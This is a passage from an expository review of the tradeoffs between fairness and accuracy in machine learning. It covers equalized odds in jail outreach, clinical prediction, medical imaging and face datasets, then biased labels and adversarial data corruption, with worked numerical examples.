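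The initial Johnson County test is more precise in one way, because it compares each model with its own corrected version on the same people. The average change was close to zero, and if the changes followed a bell curve, about 95% of models changed by less than 1.8 points. But all the models were tested on the same period, so the result doesn't show how much the loss varies from year to year. Changes this small can also arise by chance. If 40 of 500 places go to different people, and everyone who gains or loses a place has a 50% risk, chance alone gives the change in precision a standard deviation of about 0.9 points.

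The evidence makes a large loss unlikely, especially since all four settings gave similar results, but it can't distinguish no loss from a loss of one or two percentage points. In Johnson County, a loss of 2 points would mean that ten fewer of the 500 places went to people who would otherwise return to jail.

### From equal recall to full equalized odds

Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, which Rodolfa and colleagues did not impose. In the earlier example with 100 places, suppose group A has 1,000 people and group B has 300. After the programme equalizes recall at 20%, it selects 24 of A's 770 negatives and 12 of B's 210. The false positive rates are 3.1% and 5.7%, so the equalized odds violation is 0.026.

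A programme that accepts a tolerance of 0.05 can stop there. To reach exact equality, it needs a shared false positive rate f and a shared true positive rate t that still fill the 100 places:

320t + 980f = 100

Group B is harder to predict, so its ROC curve limits the rates both groups can share. The best shared point has a TPR of about 17.3% and an FPR of about 4.6%. At that point, the programme reaches 55 true positives instead of 64. Equalizing recall lowers precision by 1 point, and equalizing false positive rates as well lowers it by almost 9 more. That second step lowers accuracy over all 1,300 people by only about 1.3 points.

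Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness*, tested full equalized odds with places for 25% of people. A single threshold had a recall of 70% on census income data, 41% on COMPAS and 44% on diabetes data. Their equalized-odds baseline had a recall of 24% to 26% on all three, about the same as random selection. They conclude that when places are few, strict fairness often cancels out the value of prediction.

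That conclusion goes too far, because their baselines are probably far from the best possible. Their demographic parity baseline selected only 0.9% of the diabetes patients, although the limit was 25%. In the census income model described earlier, all four racial groups can share a TPR of 65.2% and an FPR of 14.8%. A classifier with those rates approves about 33% of people, and a lottery among them for the available places would satisfy equalized odds exactly and reach about 49% of the positives, nearly twice as many as random selection. Singh and colleagues compared men and women, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a recall of 26% is unlikely to be the best available.

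*Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (Rodolfa, Yoder and colleagues, 2025), a later study in Johnson County, gives some indirect evidence about false positive rates in a real programme. It plots the model's ROC curves by race and ethnicity, and the curves are similar near the top of the score range, where the county selects people. If the curves were identical there, equal recall would mean equal false positive rates.

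Similar-looking curves are weak evidence for this, because every ROC curve starts at the same corner. In the example, the false positive rates of 3.1% and 5.7% would be close together on a full plot, but removing that gap lowered precision by almost 9 points. Further down the score range, the Johnson County curves diverge and the model predicts less well for Black people, so exact equalized odds would probably lower precision more if the county selected people from that range.

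The 2025 study also includes a field trial, which supports selecting the highest-risk people first. Among people in the highest-risk tier who received no extra outreach, 51% returned to jail within a year. Outreach raised this tier's use of the county's mental health services by 10.8 percentage points, from 16%. In the lower tiers, outreach had small and inconsistent effects on arrests and jail bookings. The trial did not measure how recall-equalizing thresholds affect precision in practice, because the team planned to use them later, when the county adopted the system for regular use.

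## Medical records and images: when equality lowers performance for every group

Cruz and Hardt suggested that separate thresholds did so well on census data because the underlying score was already close to ideal. A score based on an X-ray, or on a hospital record with hundreds of thousands of possible entries, is less likely to be that good, so the training method matters more. In several large experiments, training for equal error rates made predictions worse for every group, including the group that already had the worst predictions.

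### Hospital records

Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, trained neural networks on three American databases.

| Database | Patients | Features | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| STARR (Stanford's hospitals) | 198,644 | 539,823 | Death in hospital; stay of seven days or more; readmission within 30 days |
| Optum (insurance claims) | 8,074,571 | 438,369 | Stay of seven days or more; readmission within 30 days |
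| MIMIC-III (intensive care in Boston) | 26,170 | 21,026 | Death in intensive care; death in hospital; more than three days in intensive care; more than seven |

They compared patients by age, by sex and, except in Optum, by race and ethnicity. That made 25 combinations of database, outcome and attribute.

The networks output a risk, and Pfohl and colleagues measured the violation without choosing a threshold. Among people with the same outcome, such as readmission, they compared the distribution of each group's predicted risks with the distribution for all groups combined. They used the earth mover's distance, which is the average amount by which predictions would have to shift for the two distributions to match. If matching required raising all of a group's predictions by 3 percentage points, the distance would be 0.03. The violation is the sum of these distances over every group and both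 outcomes. If it is zero, the groups have the same true and false positive rates at every threshold, and therefore the same ROC curve, which is a much stricter condition than having curves that share one point.

During training, each network minimized its prediction error plus λ times a penalty for differences between the groups' predictions. Pfohl and colleagues tried ten values of λ, from 0.001 to 10. With few exceptions, raising the equalized-odds penalty steadily lowered performance in every group, whether measured by the area under the ROC curve, average precision or prediction error. The predicted risks also became less reliable as probabilities.

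Without a penalty, the Stanford readmission model had an area under the curve of 0.80 for patients in the "other" category, 0.78 for Asian, 0.77 for Hispanic, 0.71 for white and 0.66 for Black patients. Exact equality requires identical curves, which have identical areas. Unless the network learns to rank Black patients better, the area for every other group must therefore fall to 0.66 or lower.

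A different penalty, for demographic parity, did raise the figure for Black patients, from 0.66 to 0.69. The ordinary network might have failed to learn something useful about them, but the evidence is weak. The test set was a tenth of the data, so it had about 780 Black patients, of whom about 45 returned within 30 days. With so few returning, each figure has a standard error of about 0.045.

Penalizing unequal predictions doesn't always make them more equal. In the same readmission task, the strongest penalty for unequal predictions between readmitted men and women raised the violation from 0.0056 to 0.0069. Pfohl and colleagues also warn that imposing fairness as a constraint, instead of adding a penalty, might reduce performance less than their method did.

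### Losses that training adds

A fall in every group's accuracy doesn't prove that the training was flawed. In the earlier example, where the groups had different base rates but the same ROC curve, using one of the best common points lowered both groups' accuracy from 81% to 75%.

The area under the curve is a better test, because it doesn't change when a group moves along its curve. If it falls, the ranking of patients within the group has become worse. Equalized odds may require a worse ranking in the well-predicted groups, but not in a group whose curve is below all the others, because the other groups only have to come down to that curve. If the curves cross, every group may lose a little. A large fall in the worst-predicted group therefore suggests that the training method is the cause.

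Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, found the same pattern in images. They trained large networks on CelebA's celebrity photographs to recognise 13 attributes, such as "smiling" and "eyeglasses". They measured violations of equalized odds by adding the TPR gap between men and women to the FPR gap. The table gives averages over the 13 attributes for an ordinary network, a network with a penalty for unequal scores among positives, and a network trained with extra synthetic images.

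| | Ordinary | Penalty | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 92.5% | 91.1% | 92.6% |
| Accuracy, better-predicted group | 94.5% | 94.4% | 94.4% |
| Accuracy, worse-predicted group | 90.1% | 87.9% | 90.4% |
| Higher TPR | 73.9% | 56.1% | 74.1% |
| Lower TPR | 61.3% | 52.3% | 59.8% |
| Sum of gaps, in points | 16.5 | 5.1 | 19.3 |

The penalty removed more than two-thirds of the equalized odds violation, but almost all of the lost accuracy was in the group where accuracy was already lower. The accuracy gap between the groups grew from 4.3 to 6.6 points. With the penalty, the network found fewer of the positives in both groups, which moves it towards the trivial solution of marking everyone negative.

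Most of the fall in TPR was unnecessary. The penalty targets equal opportunity, which lets each group stay on its own ROC curve. A group's accuracy peaks at its own best TPR and declines on either side, so the best shared TPR is between the two groups' unconstrained values. If the ordinary network's threshold was close to the most accurate one for each group, the best shared TPR is between 61% and 74% on average. The penalized network's TPRs were 52% and 56%.

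All seven existing fairness methods that Zietlow and colleagues tested lowered accuracy in the worse-predicted group, by between 0.1 and 5.1 points. FairMixup, which blends training examples from different groups, caused the largest loss. It cut the sum of the gaps from 10.1 to 4.3 points, but it also cut overall TPR from 79% to 47%. Another method, domain-independent training, raised the lower TPR from 57% to 66% and the higher one from 72% to 76%, but its accuracy fell because it produced more false positives. For a disease that is dangerous to miss, the higher TPRs might outweigh the extra false positives.

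### Why penalties fail on networks that memorize

Zietlow and colleagues explain the losses by splitting a classifier's error into noise, bias and variance. Noise comes from disagreement in the labels, bias from a model too simple to fit the pattern, and variance from the model's dependence on the particular examples it trained on.

A simple model trained on a small table makes many mistakes on its training data, mainly because of noise and bias, and it makes similar mistakes on new people. A penalty that balances the training errors between groups will therefore roughly balance the errors on new people too. A large image network can fit its training images almost perfectly, even when their labels are random. Its training TPR is then near 100% and its FPR near zero in both groups, so the penalty has almost nothing to correct. The gap on new images comes from variance, which can't be seen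 in the training errors. Zietlow and colleagues suggest that penalties narrow this gap by disrupting training, which adds errors in every group, and adds the most in groups that had few.

If variance is the problem, more varied examples should help. Zietlow and colleagues used an image generator to blend each photograph with similar ones that have the same label. An adaptive version, shown in the last column of the table, uses held-out photographs to find the group with the lowest accuracy, then makes more images for that group. It raised accuracy in the worse-predicted group by 0.2 points but widened the gaps in error rates, making the classifier less fair by equalized odds.

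They got a different result when they formed four groups by sex and true label. Each group's accuracy is then the true positive or true negative rate for one sex, and the adaptive method focuses on the lowest of the four. With 160,000 training images and 32 attributes, the lowest rate rose from 61.7% to 68.1%, and the violation of equalized odds, measured as the sum of the gaps, fell from 30.9 to 19.3 points. Overall accuracy fell by 1.6 points, from 87.4% to 85.8%.

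### How far image models are from the frontier

Dehdashtian, Sadeghi and Boddeti (2024), in *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them*, tried to estimate the frontier for images. They measured violations of equalized odds by the mean of the TPR and FPR gaps. Their method trains a network to produce features that depend strongly on the label but, once the label is known, only weakly on the group. A weight between zero and one sets the balance between these two aims, and varying it traces the frontier.

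The researchers predicted "high cheekbones" on CelebA for four groups formed by sex and age, and employment on census records from Washington State, with age as the protected attribute. The estimated frontier for equalized odds was about 20 points below perfect accuracy when large violations were allowed and about 40 points below when they were not, so strict equality would lower accuracy by about 20 points.

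That is far more than other CelebA results suggest. Chen and colleagues lost at most 5.1 points when they aimed for a violation of 1% on three other attributes, although they compared only two groups at a time. The estimated curve is also not a true upper limit. Dehdashtian and colleagues say that their method is not guaranteed to find the best solution and probably falls short of it, which would make the curve too low. The curve could also be too high, because they fitted and measured it on the same data. A network large enough to memorize every image would score 100% with no violation, whatever the real frontier was, so the estimate depends on the network as well as the data.

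The effect is clearest on FairFace, a set of face photographs from seven racial groups, where the task was to predict sex. Dehdashtian and colleagues found no conflict between accuracy and fairness there. Their best estimate was 97.9% accuracy with a fairness violation of 1.1 points, while three existing fairness methods reached 91.6% to 93.4% with violations of 2.1 to 3.0 points. Memorization may explain some of this difference.

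They also placed more than 1,000 publicly available image models on the same plots. On CelebA, the most accurate models reached the estimated frontier, but only at violations above 11 points. On FairFace, a few went beyond it, probably because they had trained on much larger image collections. Among the more than 900 models trained on labelled images, the more accurate ones tended to have smaller gaps, which supports the case for better data. But among the roughly 100 models that classify images by matching them to text descriptions, the more accurate ones tended to have larger gaps on FairFace.

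### Chest X-rays at one hospital

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, reached a more encouraging result at first. They trained 3,456 networks on 357,167 chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, varying the diagnosis, the protected attribute, the training method and its settings. They measured the violation of equalized odds as the gap between groups in a single error rate. For each disease, this was the share of patients with the disease that the network missed. For the label "No Finding", it was the share of sick patients that the network declared healthy, which is a false positive for that label.

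Ordinary networks had gaps of up to 30 points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100. For an enlarged heart, the gap was about 20 points. Methods that reweight the worst-off group or remove age information from the network's features closed that gap while keeping a similar area under the curve. Yang and colleagues found similar tradeoffs for eye and skin images, in which small losses in performance removed much of the gap.

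These frontiers look much flatter than Pfohl and colleagues' results partly because the test is easier. A developer can equalize the share of missed patients at one threshold by moving one group's scores up or down, which doesn't change the ranking within that group. This may worsen the other error rate, which the frontier doesn't include. For "No Finding", the fairer networks did have lower average precision, and the reliability of their predicted probabilities differed more between groups.

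The features that the networks extracted from an X-ray often revealed the patient's age, sex and race. Networks whose features carried more of this information tended to have larger gaps between groups, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.82 in the five cases Yang and colleagues report. Yang and colleagues suspect that the networks use this information as a shortcut, for example by treating old age itself as a sign of disease.

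### Moving to another hospital

A model can lose equalized odds at a new hospital even if nobody changes it. A different disease rate alone doesn't cause this, because each group's error rates stay the same if the X-rays of its sick and healthy patients look as they did at the original hospital.

A change in the disease rate can still make the chosen point a bad one. If 70% of patients in both groups are sick, the best common point on the earlier shared curve is (0.4, 0.9), with 81% accuracy. At a hospital where 30% are sick, that point still satisfies equalized odds, but its accuracy is 69%, while (0.1, 0.6) would give 81%.

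Equalized odds fails when the images change more for one group than for another. If older patients at the second hospital arrive at a later stage of disease, the network may detect their illness more often while its TPR for young patients stays the same. Yang and colleagues write the new gap as the old gap plus the difference between the changes in the two groups. One of their networks, trained on X-rays from Stanford, had a gap of 0.1 points between men and women in the share of sick patients it classified as healthy. In Boston the gap was 3.2 points, because the error rate had risen by 0.8 points for men and 3.9 for women.

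Yang and colleagues tested the Boston networks on almost 500,000 X-rays from five other collections in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Networks that performed well in Boston generally performed well elsewhere, but fairness carried over much less reliably. In five of 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute, networks with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere, and in three more the relationship was only weakly positive. Networks on the Boston frontier often weren't on the frontier at the other sites. Old thresholds are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because they chose a separate threshold for each dataset.

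They then asked how a developer with only Boston data should choose a network. On average, picking the network whose features revealed least about the patient's group gave smaller gaps at other sites than picking the one with the smallest gap in Boston. The published p-values for this comparison are as low as 10⁻⁹⁴, but they appear to compare sets of 1,000 resampled averages. Drawing more resamples would make them even smaller, so they are a poor guide to the strength of the evidence.

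The review *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* found that models lost up to 24% of their specificity (1 − FPR) at outside sites, although sensitivity (the TPR) stayed above 85% in most tests. A loss that large would create a wide FPR gap if it mainly affected one group. Yang and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration doesn't require tests at outside sites, and they recommend continuously monitoring performance for each group once a model is in use.

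Hospitals can also use federated learning to train one model together without sharing their records. Equality across all their patients doesn't guarantee equality at each hospital. If the TPRs for groups A and B are 90% and 70% at one hospital and 70% and 90% at another of the same size and mix, both groups average 80%. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *FedFACT*, limit both the combined gap and the gap at each site. They tested the method on simulated sites made from four datasets. These results are for demographic parity, so the gaps are in approval rates.

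| | COMPAS | Adult | CelebA | ENEM (Brazilian exam data) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, no limit | 69.7% | 84.5% | 89.1% | 72.5% |
| Accuracy, both limits | 67.3% | 82.7% | 87.1% | 71.2% |
| Combined gap, before and after | 0.277, 0.014 | 0.177, 0.013 | 0.144, 0.009 | 0.216, 0.006 |
| Worst site's gap, before and after | 0.359, 0.064 | 0.231, 0.027 | 0.131, 0.017 | 0.219, 0.020 |

The loss on CelebA is 2.1 points, about the same as on the tabular datasets. Chai and colleagues' retraining for equalized odds gave similar results. Enforcing equality doesn't seem to lower performance more just because the data are images. Zhang and colleagues report that their method also did better overall on equalized odds than the methods they compared it with.

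The method mattered more than the type of data. The table shows the version that adjusts a finished model. A version that builds the limits into training reached only 61.2% on COMPAS and left a larger combined gap, 0.041. Part of the difference is because this version also had to make predictions without access to the person's group.

### The levelling-down objection

Philosophers and lawyers call it levelling down when a rule creates equality by making the better-off worse off without helping anyone. Equalized odds can do this, as in a hypothetical clinic that tests 1,000 patients from each of two groups, A and B, with 400 sick patients in each. The test finds 90% of the sick patients in A and 70% in B, with a false positive rate of 10% in both. Lowering the threshold for B would find 90% of its sick patients too, but would raise its false positive rate to 30%.

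| | Missed, A | Missed, B | False alarms, A | False alarms, B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 40 | 120 | 60 | 60 | 86% |
| Equalized odds, fewer cases found in A | 120 | 120 | 60 | 60 | 82% |
| Equalized odds, more false alarms in both | 40 | 40 | 180 | 180 | 78% |
| Equal opportunity, lower threshold for B | 40 | 40 | 60 | 180 | 84% |
| A training penalty that harms both | 140 | 140 | 60 | 60 | 80% |
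| Better data on B | 40 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 90% |

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, trace the problem to a gap in the criterion, which requires equal rates without specifying how high those rates should be. Developers usually choose the most accurate classifier that qualifies, which is the second row of the table. The clinic then misses 80 more sick patients in A, and no one in B is better off. Mittelstadt and colleagues therefore see levelling down as often the best solution to the task developers have set, not as a sign of software failure.

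They describe two situations in which equality doesn't lower performance for every group. One is a failure to find the most accurate fair model, and the other is a model too simple to treat the groups differently. If the majority determines a model's single cutoff, a fairness rule may move it to suit the minority, which then gains. But simplicity doesn't guarantee that either group gains. In the earlier example where the developer had only yes-or-no decisions and didn't know the group, adding noise made both groups worse off.

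Defenders of equal error rates can answer that accuracy is the wrong goal for a clinic. If a missed illness is as bad as five false alarms, the best policy without any fairness rule is the one in the fourth row, where sick patients in B already have the same chance of detection as those in A. This is a good argument for equal opportunity but a weaker one for equalized odds, which would still require 120 extra false alarms in A that benefit nobody.

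The objection is also weaker when the number of places is fixed. In the public programmes described earlier, a place that one group loses goes to someone in the other, so equal recall redistributes help. By contrast, diagnosing one patient correctly doesn't prevent another from being diagnosed correctly.

Better data on group B (the last row of the table) would help under any rule, and Hardt and colleagues argue that requiring equality gives decision makers a reason to collect it. In lending, much of the loss falls on the lender, who can act to reduce it, but in the clinic, patients in group A bear the loss until the data improve. The clinic could also collect the data without first making its test worse.

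Zietlow and colleagues recommend measuring each group's error on held-out cases, gathering more examples from the group with the highest error, retraining, and repeating. Under certain conditions, this procedure minimizes the highest error of any group. It can reduce errors caused by too few examples or examples that are too similar. If a disease is harder to see in one group's X-rays, more X-rays won't remove the difference, and the clinic may need another kind of test.

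Pfohl and colleagues doubt that adjusting a model's error rates is enough to reduce health disparities, because these disparities also depend on unequal access to care and on what doctors do with a prediction. They advise developers to involve patients in the design and to accept that sometimes they should not use a model.

Another response is to score fairness by how the worse-off group fares instead of by the size of a gap. Zietlow and colleagues judge a classifier by its accuracy in the worst-predicted group. *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (2022) uses the benefit to the worse-off group, and in its lending example several rules raised that benefit while the bank still made a profit. Making the better-off group worse off can't improve either score. In the clinic, the second row scores no better than having no rule, because B still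 has 120 missed patients. Neither score should rest on the true positive rate alone, however, since a test that calls everyone sick would score perfectly.

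## Biased labels: when enforcing equality raises true accuracy

The clinic in the previous example knew which patients were sick. Most developers have only a recorded label, such as an arrest, a diagnosis or a manager's rating, and they measure accuracy against that label. If the labels are wrong more often for one group, a classifier's measured accuracy can fall while it makes more correct decisions.

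Two kinds of bias can cause this. Label bias means group membership influences the recorded label. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) gives the example of using grades as a stand-in for potential when structural discrimination gives one group higher grades for the same potential. Selection bias means the people in the data differ from the population in a way that distorts the link between group and label. A lender learns who repays only among the people it approves. It can compensate by giving more weight to the kinds of applicants it rarely approves, but its estimates become unstable if it has very few of them.

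### Less accurate on the record, more accurate in fact

Suppose a company wants to screen job applicants and has records of 1,000 past applicants, 800 from group A and 200 from group B. Half of each group is qualified. The only feature is a test, which 80% of qualified and 20% of unqualified applicants pass. The labels are ratings by managers, who rated everyone in A correctly but rated half of the qualified applicants in B as unqualified.

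| | Applicants | Truly qualified | Recorded as qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, passed the test | 400 | 320 | 320 |
| A, failed | 400 | 80 | 80 |
| B, passed the test | 100 | 80 | 40 |
| B, failed | 100 | 20 | 10 |

According to the recorded labels, most applicants in B who passed the test are unqualified. The classifier with the highest recorded accuracy therefore accepts applicants in A who passed and rejects everyone in B. The next table compares it with the best classifiers under two fairness rules. The developer can check these rules only against the recorded labels.

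| Rule | Recorded accuracy | True accuracy | Recorded violation | True violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 74% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Equal opportunity | 77% | 80% | 0.20 | 0 |
| Equalized odds | 69% | 72% | 0 | 0.20 |

Under equal opportunity, the company accepts everyone who passed the test. Its decisions match 20 fewer recorded labels but 60 more true ones, so measured accuracy falls by 2 points while true accuracy rises by 6. Equalized odds gives lower accuracy than no rule on both measures.

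### When equal opportunity finds the right classifier

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, worked out when applying a fairness rule to biased training data produces the best classifier for the true labels. In their model, the labels for group A are correct, but the data on group B can be biased in two ways. Some people in B may be missing, with positives and negatives missing at different rates, and some of the remaining positives may be mislabeled as negative.

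They also assume that the best classifier for the true labels approves the same share of each group and is wrong equally often in each, with its errors spread evenly. The groups then have equal base rates, and this classifier satisfies equalized odds on the true labels. Write

- g for group B's share of the population,
- e for the best classifier's error rate,
- k₁ and k₀ for the shares of B's positives and negatives that remain in the data,
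- m for the share of B's remaining positives that have the wrong label.

Equal opportunity on the biased data recovers the best classifier if

(1 − g)(1 − 2e) + g[(1 − e)k₁(1 − 2m) − e k₀] > 0

and

(1 − g)(1 − 2e) + g[(1 − e)k₀ − e k₁(1 − 2m)] > 0.

The first condition ensures that the best classifier is more accurate on the recorded labels than rejecting everyone, and the second ensures that it is more accurate than accepting everyone. In the hiring example, g = 0.2, e = 0.2, m = 0.5 and nobody is missing, so the left-hand sides are 0.44 and 0.64. The first condition would fail only if B made up at least three-quarters of the applicants. Rejecting everyone would then be at least as accurate on the recorded labels as any other rule that satisfies equal opportunity.

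The constraint works because of group A. If a classifier rejected everyone in B, which looks accurate on the recorded labels, equal opportunity would require it to reject everyone qualified in A too, and that would lose far more accuracy. If B is at most a quarter of the population and the best classifier is wrong less than a third of the time, the conditions hold however many of B's positives are missing or mislabelled, as long as some remain. However, the proof assumes unlimited data. If managers had mislabelled 99% of the qualified applicants in B, the company would have only one recorded positive from which to estimate B's true positive rate.

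The company could also reweight the data, counting each recorded positive in B three times so that B's recorded base rate matches A's. Blum and Stangl prove that reweighting works if positives are missing or if they are mislabelled, but it can fail when several biases occur together. Suppose B really has 100 positives and 300 negatives. If two-thirds of the negatives are missing and half of the positives have the wrong label, the data show 50 positives and 150 negatives. The base rate is still 25%, so reweighting changes nothing.

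In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma and Deshpande (2023) prove that Blum and Stangl's conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. They also extend the result to errors that are more common for some people than others, and to any data if the classifier may leave uncertain cases undecided. They acknowledge that such simple models can't faithfully represent historical and social bias.

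The example simplifies by assuming that the managers mislabel B's positives at random. Suppose instead that all 50 of their mistakes involved applicants who had passed the test. B's recorded positives would then be 30 who passed and 20 who failed, so accepting only those who passed would appear to give a true positive rate of 60% instead of 80%. To match A's 80%, the company would also accept half of B's applicants who failed. True accuracy would be 77%, which is still better than with no rule but 3 points below the best.

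### Why equalized odds can make things worse

Random mislabelling leaves the recorded true positive rate unchanged, because the positives that keep their label are a random sample of all positives. It does change the recorded false positive rate, because some of the people recorded as negative are really positive. If w is their share of the recorded negatives, then

recorded FPR = (1 − w) × true FPR + w × true TPR.

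In group B, 50 of the 150 recorded negatives are really qualified, so w is one-third. The best classifier has a true FPR of 20% and a TPR of 80%, which gives a recorded FPR of 40%. Most of the accepted people recorded as unqualified are really qualified, but their wrong labels make the company appear to be accepting too many unqualified people from B.

B looks hard to predict in the recorded data, so equalized odds then requires worse decisions about A to match. The company has to accept about 27% of A's applicants who failed the test and reject 7% of those who passed. A's true FPR doubles to 40% while B's stays at 20%, so equalizing the recorded error rates makes the true ones unequal.

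Blum and Stangl show that this problem arises even when the best classifier makes no errors. If positives are missing but none are mislabelled, the recorded true and false positive rates both stay correct, and equalized odds recovers the best classifier under the same conditions as equal opportunity. A developer therefore needs to know whether positives are missing or mislabelled.

Allowing some violation of equalized odds can give higher true accuracy than requiring exact equality. In the hiring example, the best classifier with a recorded violation of at most 0.20 is 78.5% accurate on the true labels. True accuracy peaks at 79% at a tolerance of about 0.13, then falls to 72% at exact equality. The recorded frontier doesn't show this peak, because recorded accuracy only falls as the tolerance tightens.

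### Adding bias to data on purpose

Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, tested the idea by experiment. They needed data with both true and biased labels, so they made their own. They simulated one dataset entirely, with true labels independent of group membership. For another, they treated the COMPAS recidivism labels as true, despite their known flaws, and generated biased labels from them. The groups' base rates differ in COMPAS, so they also dropped some records to make a version with equal base rates.

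Their fairness criterion was demographic parity, measured as the ratio of the two groups' selection rates. They measured accuracy by a weighted F1 score, which combines precision and recall for both labels. They compared an ordinary classifier trained on the biased labels with three fairness methods:

- a penalty for unequal selection rates in the training data,
- reweighting the training data,
- a penalty for unequal selection rates in a separate set of unlabelled data.

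They averaged the results over ten random datasets or splits, and published them as charts.

The first experiment varied the amount of label bias. Measured on the biased labels, the fairer classifiers sometimes had lower F1 scores than the ordinary classifier, as earlier studies had found. Measured on the unbiased labels, they had higher scores, and their lead grew as label bias increased. In the original COMPAS data, where base rates differ, the fairness methods lowered the F1 score on unbiased labels when there was little label bias and raised it when there was a lot.

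The second experiment held label bias at 20% and varied selection bias by including fewer positives from the protected group in the training data. The unlabelled and test data had no selection bias. The ordinary classifier became unfair to the protected group. The first two fairness methods overcorrected and became unfair to the other group, and their F1 scores fell. Only the method that used unlabelled data kept selection rates nearly equal, and it had a higher F1 score than the ordinary classifier.

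*How to be fair?* (2024) interprets these results differently, concluding that reweighting corrects selection bias but not label bias. NeurIPS accepted the original study in 2019. The reviewers thought its ideas were more interesting than those of most papers but were dissatisfied with the experiments.

The experiments give little evidence about equalized odds. A developer can check demographic parity without any labels, so wrong labels can't distort the check. In the hiring example, demographic parity would also lead the company to accept everyone who passed the test. But a developer needs labels to check equalized odds as well as to measure accuracy. Wick and colleagues recognize this and leave the effect of label bias on error-rate criteria to future work.

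### Biased features and ideal data

Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, assume instead that the labels are correct and the features are biased. In their model, a feature such as an exam score measures ability less clearly in the disadvantaged group, so that group's positives and negatives are harder to tell apart. Equalizing the groups' true positive rates then lowers accuracy on the observed data. Dutta and colleagues prove that there is always an ideal version of the disadvantaged group's data on which the same fair classifier is also the most accurate.

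In their example, exam scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and half of each group is positive. The averages are:

| | Negatives | Positives | Most accurate cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantaged group | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Disadvantaged group, observed | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Disadvantaged group, ideal | 0 | 4 | 2 |

On the observed data, the most accurate cutoffs give true positive rates of 97.7% in the advantaged group and 93.3% in the disadvantaged group. Lowering the disadvantaged group's cutoff to 2, the same as the advantaged group's, makes these rates equal but reduces the disadvantaged group's accuracy from 93.3% to 90.9%. The shared cutoff satisfies equal opportunity but not equalized odds, because the false positive rate is 15.9% in the disadvantaged group and 2.3% in the advantaged group. On the ideal data, a cutoff of 2 is the most accurate for both groups, with 97.7%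 accuracy and the same false positive and false negative rates in each.

The theorem proves that such ideal data exist mathematically, but not that they describe real people. Dutta and colleagues assume that accuracy and equal opportunity don't conflict when one can measure true ability, so their finding that the two agree follows partly from this assumption. They also assume unlimited data and measure accuracy and fairness by approximations to the error rates. Several ideal distributions may fit the same observed data, and one can't tell from those data alone which of them, if any, is correct.

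Chai and colleagues object that these assumptions about the data and the classifier are too strong for the result to generalize to real situations. Every fairness method they tested on COMPAS, Adult and CelebA reduced accuracy, but these tests can't settle the dispute because they used recorded labels and observed features.

Dutta and colleagues' more practical result is that collecting a new feature makes positives and negatives easier to separate exactly when the feature carries information about the label that the existing features lack. In their example, adding a second measurement for the disadvantaged group, with averages of 1 for negatives and 2 for positives, raises the group's best accuracy to 94.3% and its accuracy under equal opportunity to 92.7%. The loss from equalizing true positive rates therefore shrinks from 2.4 points to 1.6.

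### When an attacker corrupts the data

In Blum and Stangl's model, the errors follow a simple pattern that equal opportunity can undo. Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023) study the worst case in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*. An attacker who knows the data and the learning method can replace a share α of the training examples with anything. The developer then looks for the most accurate classifier that appears fair on the corrupted data. The possible loss of true accuracy depends on the fairness rule, even if the developer can randomize decisions.

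| Rule | Largest additional loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | Proportional to α |
| Demographic parity | Proportional to α |
| Equal opportunity | Proportional to √α |
| Equalized odds | A fixed amount that doesn't shrink with α |

The proof for equalized odds uses a very small group. Suppose group A has 990 people and group B has 10, half of each group is positive, and a classifier could predict everyone perfectly. For each person in B, an attacker adds an identical record with the opposite label. No classifier can now distinguish B's recorded positives from its recorded negatives, so B's recorded TPR and FPR are always equal. Equalized odds then requires A's TPR and FPR to be equal too, which lowers accuracy in A to 50%. Corrupting about 1% of the data therefore halves accuracy, whereas without the fairness rule it would lower accuracy by about one percentage point.

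Under equal opportunity, the attacker can do the most harm by targeting a somewhat larger group. With α = 1%, the proof uses a group that is 10% of the population, and the attacker adds fake positive examples that look identical to the group's real negatives. The developer can either approve that group's negatives or approve fewer positives in the other group, and both options reduce accuracy by at least 5 points.

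These are worst cases, and accidental errors would probably do less damage. The loss under equalized odds is also smaller when the smallest group is larger. If B were 10% of the population, adding contradictory copies of a tenth of its records would lower accuracy by about 8 points instead of 50. But the mechanism is the same as in the hiring example, where wrong labels made group B look hard to predict.

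The usual defence of requiring equal error rates is that it pushes developers to collect better data. Blum and colleagues point out that developers will therefore often apply the rule while their data are still poor, which is when it is most vulnerable.

### Tests with corrected labels

Few datasets have both a biased label and a reliable one. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) used a student dataset in which the reliable label is whether a student passed an exam, and the biased labels come from human annotators who had been primed against male students. The study's method models the labelling bias explicitly and assumes that its probability is known. It had a higher F1 score than the other fairness methods in the comparison when evaluated on the reliable labels, although the other methods appeared better when evaluated on the biased ones.

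This study provides evidence, based on real human bias, that testing on biased labels can reverse a ranking of methods. It measured differences in selection rates, so it doesn't show that equalized odds raises true accuracy. The estimates are also imprecise because only 67 girls and 82 boys had failed the exam.

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) added label bias to existing datasets and found that it harmed fairness considerably more than under-representation did. Label bias mainly lowered the disadvantaged group's true positive rate. Even when the bias was weak, leaving that group out of the training data was better than including it with biased labels.

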